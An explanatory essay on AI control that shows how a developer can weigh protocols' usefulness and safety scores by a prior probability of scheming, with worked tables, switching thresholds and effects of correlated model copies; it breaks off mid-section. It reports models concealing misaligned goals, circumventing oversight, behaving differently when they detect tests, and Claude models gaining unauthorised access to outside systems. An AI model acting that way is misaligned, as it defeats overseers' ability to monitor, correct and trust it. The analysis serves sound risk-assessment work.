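# Combining safety and usefulness scores for AI deployment through a prior probability of scheming

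## What the two scores measure and why neither decides alone

AI safety researchers say a model is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those its developer intended. Developers cannot reliably tell whether a highly capable model is scheming, and they usually want to use it anyway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this situation in the registration statement it filed in October 2026 for its planned sale of shares. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company's models do a growing share of its coding and research, but its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

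The developer still has to choose how to use the model. It can keep the model away from some tasks, check its output more or less closely, or leave it switched off. A protocol is one such set of rules and checks. To choose between protocols, the developer can summarize each with two numbers: how much useful work it yields if the model is benign, and how often it ends in serious harm if the model is trying to cause it. The choice is then a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome depends on something unknown, which here is whether the model is scheming.

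### Schemers and benign models

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for scheming. The model must be misaligned, with objectives that differ from those its developers intended; covert, hiding its objectives and abilities from the people who oversee it; and strategic, planning several steps toward its goal instead of merely reacting to its immediate situation. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Carlsmith (2023) described something narrower, a strategy that a model might follow during training. Balesni and colleagues also count a model that starts to scheme after training, in the middle of a job. The wider definition is the right one for a deployment decision, since the developer bears the same loss regardless of when the scheming began.

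Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* defines scheming in nearly the same words, as knowingly and deceptively pursuing an objective misaligned with the developer's. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, splits the idea into separate claims: the model has goals that diverge from people's, tends to pursue them of its own accord, knows they are unwelcome, and so uses subterfuge. If scheming requires all of these, it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Showing that a model can deceive when instructed to does not establish most of these claims.

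"Benign" is used here as a technical term for any model that is not scheming. A benign model still makes mistakes and cuts corners, and it may even have the wrong goals, provided it does not hide them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents from real use, classes open misalignment as "scheming-related" and reserves "scheming" for covert misalignment. The distinction is practical because a company can often notice and correct a system that openly pursues the wrong objective.

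A benign model can also do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models were taking part in security tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's investigation found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but if its finding is correct, they were benign in the technical sense.

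### Why the developer cannot simply find out

Testing can remove this doubt for weaker models. The DeepMind paper tests two abilities that it treats as prerequisites for scheming: situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about one's own deployment, and stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. A model that fails these tests very likely cannot scheme successfully, and the paper makes that argument for the Gemini models current at the time. The argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic warns in its filing that more capable models have become better at circumventing oversight, including by concealing misaligned objectives.

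Once a model has the ability, the developer must judge whether it also has the inclination, using evidence from behaviour that the model may adjust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists as a priority evaluations that still work when a model can recognise a test and may therefore understate its abilities or conceal its misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites growing experimental evidence of models that distinguish tests from deployment. It concludes that the available evidence is not enough to determine reliably whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would grow into a risk of losing control.

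Models can behave worse under test than in use, so a developer who discounts test scores on the assumption that tests flatter the model may correct in the wrong direction. A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI draws on in *How we measure alignment* (2026), compared how six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models remarked in their reasoning that they were under evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. Their guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8 per cent when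 they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions. The study covered only six models, the matching of cases was approximate, and ignoring a warning is very different from scheming.

So developers end up with verbal judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, claims that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Neither judgement puts the probability at zero, and they concern different quantities. The first is about the model itself and comes close to a probability of scheming. The second also depends on whether a misaligned model would succeed in doing catastrophic harm, so it could be low for a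 model that is quite likely to be misaligned but has little opportunity to cause such harm.

### Two policies, two scores

A policy here is a rule for what the model does in each situation it meets. The two scores rest on two assumed policies. Under the benign policy, the model does its assigned work and does not attempt harm. Under the attack policy, it tries to cause the serious harm and acts as though it knew the protocol.

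The usefulness score, *u*, is the share of the attainable value that a protocol delivers when the model follows the benign policy. If the model could do at most 1,000 engineer-hours of work and a protocol delivers 800, then *u* = 0.8. The harm probability, *h*, is the chance of serious harm under a protocol when the model follows the attack policy. If 10 of 200 trial runs under that policy end in serious harm, the estimate is *h* = 0.05. The safety score is 1 − *h*, which is 0.95 here.

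Before anyone can measure *h*, the developer has to define what counts as serious harm and over what period. A 0.001 chance of harm per task becomes a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63, chance of at least one harm over 1,000 independent tasks. The usefulness score has to cover the same period as *h* for the two to be comparable.

Published evaluations follow this convention. *Games for AI Control*, a paper by Griffin, Thomson and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, scores safety assuming the model is scheming and usefulness assuming it is "honest", meaning only that it is not scheming.

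A developer cannot reliably take both scores from a record of the real model at work. Balesni and colleagues point out that a schemer may appear cooperative under observation and pursue its own goals when the risk of detection is low. Its everyday output would then look like a benign model's, so the developer would record almost no harm under any protocol, strict or lax, and would not learn which protocols could withstand an attempt to cause harm. A model that conceals nothing can also leave a clean record if it rarely causes harm. If it does serious harm on one task in 10,000, it will get through a trial of 1,000 tasks without incident about 90 per cent of the time.

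Measuring both scores on the attack policy also fails. A model trying to cause harm may neglect its task or do it well as cover, and the checks will interrupt it for reasons that would seldom arise with a benign model. The amount of good work it produces therefore doesn't measure how much the protocol reduces usefulness in ordinary use, through delay, expense and sound work rejected by mistake.

Neither policy accurately describes the actual model. A real schemer might wait for years, or want something that falls well short of serious harm, and in that respect *h* is pessimistic. But it is pessimistic only if the attacker in the test is at least as capable as the model, because a weak attacker inflates every protocol's safety score.

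### What happens when one score decides

Suppose that a developer has four options, with scores invented for the illustration.

| Protocol | Usefulness (*u*) | Harm probability (*h*) | Safety (1 − *h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict checks | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Moderate checks | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| No checks | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A developer who looks only at safety picks the first row, not using the model, because an unused model does no harm and gets the maximum safety score of 1. Griffin and colleagues give this as their reason for measuring usefulness. The developer would make the same choice for every model, however trustworthy, and so could make it without measuring anything.

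A developer who looks only at usefulness picks the last row. They would keep checks that increase usefulness overall by catching a benign model's mistakes, but drop every check whose sole purpose is to stop a schemer, because under the benign policy there is no schemer to stop. They would make the same choice for every model, including one they have strong reason to suspect.

Together, the two scores can rule out a protocol that is worse than another on both. A fifth protocol with a usefulness of 0.55 and a harm probability of 0.12 would be worse than strict checks on both scores, and no opinion about the model could justify preferring it. The scores alone can't decide between strict and moderate checks, because moving from strict to moderate gains 0.25 of the attainable value but raises the harm probability by 0.08.

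A developer could set a minimum safety score, say 0.95, and choose the most useful protocol that meets it. But a sensible minimum depends on how likely the model is to be scheming, so the developer still has to estimate that probability. In this example, a minimum of 0.95 selects strict checks. If the model is almost certainly benign, the developer gives up 0.40 of the attainable value for almost no reduction in risk. If it is almost certainly scheming, a 2 per cent chance of serious harm may be far too much, and the developer has little reason to expect the 0.60 of useful work in return.

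The two scores of a protocol never apply to the same model. The developer gets the extra 0.25 of usefulness only if the model is benign, and faces the extra 0.08 of danger only if it is scheming. How much each difference should count therefore depends on how probable each case is. This differs from trading off a car's price against its speed, where the car has both and the buyer decides how much each matters. Preference matters here too, but only later, when someone has to say how bad the harm would be.

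Balesni and colleagues divide the risk in the same way. They multiply the probability that a model can scheme, the probability that it will if it can, and the probability of an unacceptable outcome if it does. The product of the first two is the probability of scheming, *p*, and *h* corresponds to the third. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, *p* is 0.05 and the risk is 0.0025, or one in 400. Balesni and colleagues warn that current methods would very likely give miscalibrated numbers, and they value the calculation mainly because it helps organize the reasoning. The calculation also measures only risk, which is sufficient for arguing that a deployment is safe enough. A developer choosing between protocols must also consider the case where the model isn't scheming. To do this, the developer expresses harm in units of useful work, then weights usefulness by 1 − *p* and harm by *p*.

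## The expected-value formula and what it leaves out

A full expected-value calculation includes both the usefulness and the harm expected from a benign model, and both for a schemer. Weighting usefulness by 1 − *p* and harm by *p* counts only the benign model's usefulness and the schemer's harm. It leaves out the possibility that a benign model has a serious accident, and the great deal of good work a schemer may do before it attacks, or without ever attacking.

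### The four cells

| | Value of the work | Expected cost of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Benign model (probability 1 − *p*) | *u* | *aL* |
| Scheming model (probability *p*) | *w* | *hL* |

In the table, *a* is the chance that a benign model causes serious harm by accident, and *w* is the value of a schemer's work, on the same scale as *u*. The loss *L* is the harm measured on that scale. If full use of the model over the period would be worth $10 million, then *L* = 100 is a harm that costs $1 billion.

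The expected value of a protocol is the average of the two rows, weighted by their probabilities:

EV = (1 − *p*)(*u* − *aL*) + *p*(*w* − *hL*)

The two scores give *u* and *h* but not *a* or *w*, so a developer who has only the scores must make assumptions about *a* and *w*.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AI safely, explains how the formula can do without the missing cells. In one of the post's definitions, usefulness is the expected utility of a deployment if the model isn't scheming, and safety is the expected utility if it is. Each number then covers a whole row, so the weighted average omits nothing. The post then replaces the schemer's row with the probability of catastrophe given scheming, and notes that this assumes the risk of catastrophe dominates everything else about deploying a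 schemer.

That assumption is weakest for the safest protocols. With *L* = 100 and a harm probability of 0.30, a schemer's expected harm is 30, so its useful work, worth at most 1, hardly matters. With a harm probability of 0.01, the expected harm is only 1, and half a unit of useful work would offset half of that.

All four cells are zero for an unused model, because the developer measures everything relative to not using it. Leaving the model off may still be risky. A Redwood Research post describes a developer who has a competitor a year behind and thinks it would be disastrous for the competitor to catch up. This developer can count avoiding that disaster as part of the usefulness of each protocol that helps them stay ahead. The post also mentions measuring usefulness by speed, so that a safety measure might reduce usefulness as much as a 20 per cent slowdown would. The developer would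 have to work out how a change in speed affects risk before putting such a score into the formula.

### Two common versions

Both of the usual formulas set *a* to zero. They differ in what they assume about a schemer's work.

If a schemer yields no useful work, *w* is zero and the expected value is

(1 − *p*)*u* − *pLh*.

This no-work formula fits a schemer that wastes its time or whose output the developer has to throw away. If a schemer works normally until it attacks, *w* equals *u*. The usefulness terms (1 − *p*)*u* and *pu* then add up to *u*, which gives the normal-work formula:

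*u* − *pLh*.

This fits a schemer that hides by being a good worker.

Take four protocols and set *L* at 100. Protocol A has light checks, B has moderate ones, C is strict, and D is not using the model. The no-work formula gives these expected values:

| Protocol | *u* | *h* | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.919 | 0.641 | −2.145 | −14.525 |
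| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.794 | 0.742 | 0.220 | −2.100 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.350 | −0.250 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | | | A | B | C | D |

For B at *p* = 0.01, the usefulness term is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792 and the harm term is 0.01 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.05, which leaves 0.742. The same calculation for A subtracts 0.30 from 0.9405. A is the more useful protocol, but at this prior its extra harm costs more than its extra work is worth. Each of the four protocols is the best choice at one of these priors, although none of their scores has changed. (The exact values of *p* at which the choice switches follow from the same formula.)

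With the normal-work formula, A is still best at *p* = 0.001 (value 0.920), B at 0.01 (0.750), and C at 0.1 (0.400). C and D tie at zero when *p* = 0.5. The formulas give different answers at *p* = 0.4, where C is worth −0.10 if a schemer does no useful work and +0.10 if it works normally. A developer would therefore leave the model off if using the no-work formula, but run it with strict checks if using the normal-work formula.

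The two formulas agree closely at low priors because the odds of scheming are then close to the probability. Dividing every protocol's no-work value by 1 − *p* doesn't change how the protocols rank, and it gives *u* − [*p*/(1 − *p*)]*Lh*, which is the normal-work formula with the odds in place of the probability. At *p* = 0.01 the odds are 0.0101, so the difference is negligible. At *p* = 0.5 the odds are 1, twice the probability. A developer who thinks scheming is unlikely can use either formula.

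### When the missing cells change the ranking

Leaving out a cell doesn't change the ranking if it would add or subtract the same amount for every option. The usual exception is D, not using the model. A loss that is identical under A, B and C doesn't change their order, but it does make all three worse relative to D. If the amounts differ between protocols, leaving out the cell can change which option ranks first only if the difference is larger than the gap between the best option and a rival.

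Accidents by a benign model carry a weight of 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 for a model the developer trusts, so a tiny accident rate can lower expected value as much as a large probability of harm from a scheming model. At *p* = 0.001, protocol A's harm probability of 0.30 lowers its expected value by 0.03, and an accident probability of 0.0003 lowers it by the same amount. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 0.002 under A and 0.0005 under B. The value of A then falls from 0.919 to 0.719 and that of B from 0.794 to 0.744, so B becomes the better protocol even though the risk from scheming hasn't changed.

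The developer could account for accidents in the usefulness score by subtracting *aL* from *u*. But *a* is hard to measure, because an accident that happens once in 2,000 deployments would seldom occur in an ordinary usefulness trial.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, count accidents separately when calculating risk. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The case limits the chance of unacceptable harm from three months of use to 1 in 10,000. A single death or a loss above $10 million would count as unacceptable. The case allots half of this risk to human malice and splits the rest equally between scheming and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each. Barrett and colleagues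 acknowledge that they did not derive the overall target, so the figures illustrate a method and don't estimate how common either kind of harm is.

Equal allowances for scheming and mistakes require very different limits on *h* and *a* in the four-cell table. If *p* were 0.01, a harm probability of 1 in 400 would use up the scheming allowance, while the accident chance would have to stay near 1 in 40,000. The company's case is stricter and assumes that the model is misaligned. That is a sensible precaution when testing a deployment against a fixed limit, but it doesn't work for choosing between protocols. In the running example, setting *p* to 1 makes D the best choice by either formula, however the model has behaved. Barrett and colleagues also note that a real decision would have to weigh the cost of the controls against the expected gain in productivity, which their case doesn't do.

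Some of the company's safeguards would stop both kinds of harm. Hard physical limits on a robot's movements, for example, protect people nearby whether the faulty code came from a schemer or an honest mistake. A developer who leaves *a* out of the formula will undervalue these safeguards, most of all when *p* is low.

If a schemer underperforms, its work is worth between nothing and the normal amount, so the missing cell adds at most *pu* to a protocol's no-work value. At *p* = 0.1 this is 0.08 for B and 0.05 for C. C leads B by 0.13, so it stays ahead however much work the schemer does. At *p* = 0.4 the missing cell affects whether to deploy the model under C, because C is better than leaving the model off only if a schemer would do more than half the work of a benign model. When a schemer holds back the same fraction of its work under every protocol, the ranking falls between those of the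 two formulas. If both formulas rank the same protocol first, the developer doesn't need to know the fraction to choose the best one.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), an economics paper, models a designer who chooses how much patient information to give an AI that advises on treatment. The AI's goal is either the same as the designer's or the opposite. Each correct treatment is worth 1, each unnecessary one −1, and leaving a patient untreated 0. The designer maximises (1 − α) times the best-case payoff plus α times the worst-case payoff, where α can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

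Suppose 70 per cent of a group needs treatment. Without the AI, the best plan is to treat everyone, for a payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With an aligned AI and the right information, the designer treats exactly the patients who need it and gets 0.7. A hostile AI can misdirect the treatments, but its advice must stay consistent with the known 70 per cent, so the designer still treats 70 per cent of the group. Only 30 per cent don't need treatment, so at least 40 per cent of the group are treated correctly, and the worst-case payoff is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

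That 0.4 is the value of the schemer's work, and leaving it out changes the decision. With α = 0.4, the full calculation gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, which is better than the 0.4 available without the AI. Without the work term, the worst case is −0.3 and the total drops to 0.30, so the designer would reject the AI. Fudenberg and Liang's best case also assumes that the extra information is as predictive as it could be. Their formula therefore favors the AI if α is read as a plain probability of misalignment.

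A schemer's work can also have negative value. Balesni and colleagues list, among other threats, a model that produces subtly flawed safety research. If the developer builds on such research, *w* is negative and has no obvious lower limit, so a bound of zero to *pu* no longer applies. To avoid counting that damage twice, the developer has to decide in advance whether to include it in *w* or treat it as serious harm.

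**Caught attacks.** The harm probability covers only successful attacks, though failed ones also have consequences. The developer spends time investigating and probably loses the use of the model, but also learns that it was scheming, which may prevent much greater damage elsewhere. Suppose that *p* = 0.1 and that the checks catch 90 per cent of attacks under B but 40 per cent under C, where the model has fewer openings to attempt anything. If each catch has a value of −1 unit, B's expected value falls to 0.13 and C's to 0.31, so C remains the better choice. If each catch has a value of +5 units, B's rises to 0.67 and C's to 0.55, so B becomes the better choice.

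Detection may also deter attacks, because a schemer that expects to lose more from being caught than it could gain from attacking has a reason not to attack. In that case *hL* overstates the harm, and the error is largest for protocols that catch attacks reliably.

### Which factor is *p* and which is *h*

In the harm term *pLh* in both formulas, *p* combines the chance that the model can scheme with the chance that it will, and *h* is the chance that an unacceptable outcome follows. These are the three factors that Balesni and colleagues use. They define the risk over the model's whole lifecycle, so *h* has to cover the same span if the developer wants to compare results.

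Different evidence bears on each factor. Evidence that a model cannot reason its way to a covert plan lowers the chance that it can scheme. Evidence about its training, or about how it behaves when tempted, can lower the chance that it will. Balesni and colleagues consider this second kind of evidence too undeveloped to be the main support for a safety case. Deployment safeguards lower only *h*, so both formulas use the same *p* for every protocol.

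Multiplying *p* by *h* also means assuming that every schemer attacks, which is the cautious convention. If only half would ever try to cause serious harm, the harm term in the running example at *p* = 0.01 falls from 0.30 to 0.15 for A and from 0.05 to 0.025 for B. A is then worth about 0.79 and B about 0.77, so the lighter checks become the better choice.

Balesni and colleagues warn of miscalibrated estimates and don't think a safety case needs a number. In the running example, if the evidence supports *p* = 0.1 but the developer uses 0.01, they choose B over C and lose 0.13 in expected value. If they use 0.001, they choose A and lose about 2.5, more than twice everything the model could have contributed. When *p* is small, errors in *L* have the same effect as errors in *p*, because the ranking depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *L*. A prior of 0.01 with a loss of 100 leads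 to nearly the same choice as a prior of 0.001 with a loss of 1,000.

Other safety tests have a similar gap between what they measure and what a decision requires. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes estimating expected harm as the benchmark failure rate multiplied by the prevalence of the situation and the severity of the result. Current benchmarks report only the failure rate, much as a safety score reports only 1 − *h*. Prevalence differs in kind from *p*, because a developer can estimate it by counting, for example, how often users ask for copyrighted text, and the estimate becomes more accurate with more users. *p* expresses uncertainty about a single fact, which is whether a particular model is scheming.

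### More than two types of model

Models don't divide neatly into harmless workers and determined attackers. The formula extends to any number of types. If type *i* has probability *pᵢ*, does work worth *uᵢ* under a given protocol, and causes a harm of size *Lᵢ* with probability *hᵢ*, then

EV = Σ *pᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *Lᵢhᵢ*),

where the probabilities add up to 1. The four-cell table is the case with two types and one size of harm. An accident-prone benign model can be a type of its own, as can a schemer that wants something well short of catastrophe.

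Splitting the schemers can change the decision even when the total probability of scheming stays the same. At *p* = 0.1 the no-work formula favoured C, with 0.350 against 0.220 for B. Now let only 0.02 of that probability belong to determined attackers, which do no useful work and have the measured harm probabilities. The other 0.08 belongs to half-hearted schemers that do half the normal work and cause serious harm a tenth as often. The value of B is

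0.9 × 0.80 + 0.02 × (0 − 5) + 0.08 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.612.

The value of C is 0.442 and that of A is 0.053, so B is now the best choice. The developer is as suspicious of the model as before, but expects its scheming to do less harm.

Each extra type needs its own probability and a full set of scores, but a standard evaluation provides scores for only two assumed policies. A split is worth making if the types would do very different amounts of harm under the same protocol. Otherwise, one average type gives nearly the same answer with fewer guesses.

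### One draw for all copies

A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once. They all use the same weights, the numbers set in training, so whatever disposes one copy to scheme probably disposes the others too. *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an online essay, goes further and claims that either all copies of a single model are scheming or none are. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who compares this with Google, where he supposes fewer than 1 per cent of employees are spies. An AI developer with *p* = 0.01 instead faces a 1 per cent chance that its entire AI workforce is hostile, and many of the methods companies use against occasional spies do not suit that situation.

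A shared draw changes how risk builds up over many tasks. Suppose *p* is 0.01 and a schemer has a 0.001 chance of causing serious harm on each task, independent of its other tasks. The chance of at least one serious harm is then as follows.

| Tasks | One draw shared by all tasks | A fresh draw for each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.632 |

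To get the shared-draw figures, the developer calculates the chance that a scheming model causes any harm across all the tasks, then multiplies it by *p*. The result can't exceed *p*, however long the deployment, because a benign model never attempts harm. Multiplying each task's harm probability by *p* before compounding treats every task as though it had a newly chosen model. For 100,000 tasks, this overstates the chance of any harm by a factor of more than 60.

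The expected number of harms over 100,000 tasks is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1, whether each task gets a fresh draw or all tasks share one. With fresh draws, the harms occur singly and more or less at random. With a shared draw, there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of about 100. If losses simply add up, the expected loss is the same in both cases, and a developer who cares only about expected value can ignore the correlation. The correlation lowers the expected loss if one catastrophe would end the deployment, since the other 99 harms would then never happen. It raises the expected loss if many simultaneous failures would overwhelm the people repairing them, which makes 100 harms at once worse than 100 spread over several years.

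Benign accidents don't have this ceiling. If a benign model has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident on each task, its chance of at least one accident follows the fresh-draw column almost exactly and reaches 63 per cent after 100,000 tasks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that even a very small failure rate leads to many failures when people use a system millions of times. A developer who scales up a deployment should therefore expect the accident cell to grow relative to the scheming cell, at least where the aim is to avoid even one serious harm of either kind.

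Accidents aren't fully independent either. Anthropic divides the errors of AI systems into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is random, and defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Incoherence ranges from 0, where every error is systematic and produces the same outcome, to 1, where the errors are random. The independent calculation is justified only for random errors. If a flaw is systematic, every copy that meets the same situation makes the same mistake, so the developer has another shared draw to consider. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) traces correlated errors among AI agents to shared weights, architectures, training data and pressures from the training process.

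When a developer uses several different models, whether one schemes is partly independent of whether another does, but this isn't always safer. For example, two different models might each have an independent 0.1 probability of scheming. If one schemer is enough to cause the harm, the developer is exposed with probability 0.19, compared with 0.1 for two copies of one model. If the harm requires both to scheme, because an honest model would expose the other, the probability is 0.01.

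Real models are unlikely to be independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities improve, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to restore diversity. Similar errors on these test questions don't establish that models would share a disposition to scheme, but they are a reason not to trust the result of multiplying 0.1 by 0.1.

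The single draw is an approximation. Balesni and colleagues expect the most worrying schemers to have goals that stay consistent across interactions, probably because the weights encode them. A less consistent model might scheme in one conversation and not in the next. Its threat would be confined to particular deployments and easier to contain, and separate draws would be a better approximation for it.

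Misalignment could also begin in one copy of a model during use and then spread to others. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that developers' published risk assessments should cover this possibility. It says that Anthropic's risk report on its Mythos model discussed the possibility but did not account for it in the overall assessment of risk. Suppose that each of 100,000 separate jobs has a one-in-a-million chance of turning a copy into a schemer whose goals then spread to all the rest. The chance that this happens at least once is about 0.095, so a model that was almost certainly benign when training ended would have a prior of nearly 0.1 over the whole deployment. That prior would also differ between protocols, since one that kept the copies from influencing each other would lower *p* as well as *h*.

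## How the prior selects a protocol

In the running example, with the loss *L* at 100, the best protocol changes three times as the probability of scheming rises. The probability at which each change happens depends on how much usefulness the developer gives up by moving to the safer protocol and how much harm the move avoids.

### The frontier and lines of equal value

Each protocol is a point on a graph with harm probability on the horizontal axis and usefulness on the vertical axis. D (not using the model) is at the origin, C at (0.01, 0.50), B at (0.05, 0.80) and A at (0.30, 0.95). The developer wants to be at the top left, where a benign model does a lot of work and a scheming one can do little harm. Straight lines from D to C, C to B and B to A form the frontier, which rises steeply and then flattens. Any point below the frontier is less useful than the point on the frontier with the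 same harm probability.

The no-work formula ranks protocols by *u* − *oLh*, where *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of scheming. Points with the same value lie on a line with slope *oL*, and higher lines have higher values. The best protocol is the last one on the frontier that such a line touches as it slides upward.

The slope is the minimum usefulness that the developer must gain for each unit of extra harm probability. At *p* = 0.01, the odds are 0.0101 and the slope is about 1, so each extra percentage point of harm probability has to bring at least one more percentage point of usefulness. Moving from D to C adds 50 points of usefulness for one point of harm probability. Moving from C to B adds 30 points for 4, or 7.5 each, which is still above the slope. Moving from B to A adds 15 points for 25, or only 0.6 each, so the developer stops at B.

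At *p* = 0.1 the exchange rate between safety and usefulness is about 11, and switching from C to B is no longer worthwhile. A higher *p* makes the developer's line steeper, so it touches the frontier further to the left. Raising *p* therefore never leads the developer to choose a protocol with a higher harm probability, as long as the scores and *L* stay the same.

### The odds at which the choice switches

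Two protocols tie when *u*₁ − *oLh*₁ = *u*₂ − *oLh*₂. Solving for the odds gives the switching rule:

*o* = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) / [*L*(*h*₁ − *h*₂)]

The developer should use the more useful protocol if the odds of scheming are below this number and the safer one if they are above it. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*).

| Protocols that tie | Difference in *u* | Difference in *h* | Odds at the tie (*L* = 100) | *p* at the tie |
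|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 7% |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 33% |

Protocol A is best when the prior probability of scheming is below about 0.6 per cent, B from there to 7 per cent, C from 7 to 33 per cent, and D above that. B's range covers more than a factor of ten, so a developer whose estimate is near 2 per cent can choose B without refining the estimate.

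Under the normal-work formula, the same three numbers are probabilities instead of odds, so the switches come at 0.6, 7.5 and 50 per cent. Only the last switch, which determines whether to use the model at all, moves much.

The odds and *L* appear in the no-work ranking only as the product *oL*. In the running example the switches come where this product is 0.6, 7.5 and 50, whatever the two factors are. The probabilities at which the developer should switch therefore depend heavily on the size of the loss:

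| Loss (*L*) | A to B | B to C | C to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% | 43% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 7% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 4.8% |

Two people who disagree about how likely the model is to be scheming can therefore still choose the same protocol. If one puts *p* at 20 per cent and *L* at 10, the product is 2.5. If the other puts *p* at 0.3 per cent and *L* at 1,000, the product is about 3, so both should use B.

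The rule can also be used to check whether a developer's choice of protocol fits their stated beliefs. Suppose they run protocol A and say that the probability of scheming is 2 per cent, which is odds of 0.0204. A is best only if *oL* is below 0.6, so the loss must be less than about 29 times the full value of the work. If they expect a greater loss, they should run B.

When benign models can cause serious accidents, the developer replaces *u* with *u* − *aL* in the switching rule, which can eliminate the switch between protocols. With the accident chances used earlier, 0.002 under A and 0.0005 under B, both protocols are worth 0.75 if the model is benign. The numerator in the switching rule is then zero, so A and B tie only if the probability of scheming is zero, and B is better at any positive probability.

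### Mixing protocols

Some protocols are never the best choice, even though no single other protocol beats them on both scores. For example, a protocol E with a usefulness of 0.83 and a harm probability of 0.15 is more useful than B and safer than A. But the developer could instead choose randomly between A and B, using B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. This mixture is more useful than E, with a usefulness of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.86, and equally safe, with a harm probability of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.15.

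The switching rule leads to the same conclusion. E beats B only at odds below 0.003 and beats A only at odds above 0.008, so no prior makes it better than both. On the graph, E lies below the straight line from B to A, so a sliding line never touches it last. A protocol with the same harm probability and a usefulness of 0.90 would lie above the line from B to A and would be the best choice at odds between about 0.0033 and 0.01.

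A developer who maximises expected value never needs to choose between protocols at random. The value of a mixture of two protocols is the weighted average of their values, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. At the odds where A and B tie, their mixture ties with them. Mixtures matter here because comparing protocols with them shows which ones the developer can drop. Mixing also has a practical use for a developer with a fixed limit on harm. If the limit is 0.15 and only A, B and E are available, the mixture is the most useful option that meets it.

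The averages are exact only if a single random draw decides the protocol for the whole period. A developer might instead run 60 per cent of tasks under B and 40 per cent under A. If the risk accumulates evenly and independently across tasks, the harm probability is then about 0.16, close to the average. If a scheming model could tell which protocol applied to a task and behaved accordingly, the probability might be much closer to A's 0.30. The developer would therefore have to measure the combination as a separate protocol.

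### An AI of unknown alignment

The running example has three switches because its frontier bends at B and at C. If the frontier were a straight line from D to A, there would be only one switch. A would be best up to odds of 0.95/(100 × 0.30), or a probability of about 3 per cent, and D would be best above that. No protocol in between would be strictly better than both A and D. Fudenberg and Liang found a straight-line frontier in their 2025 treatment model.

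As before, a correct treatment is worth 1, an unnecessary one is worth −1, and α is the weight on the worst case. The designer knows what share of all patients need treatment and gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the designer treats every group where the reported share is at least half. A misaligned AI can lie, but its report has to agree with the known overall share.

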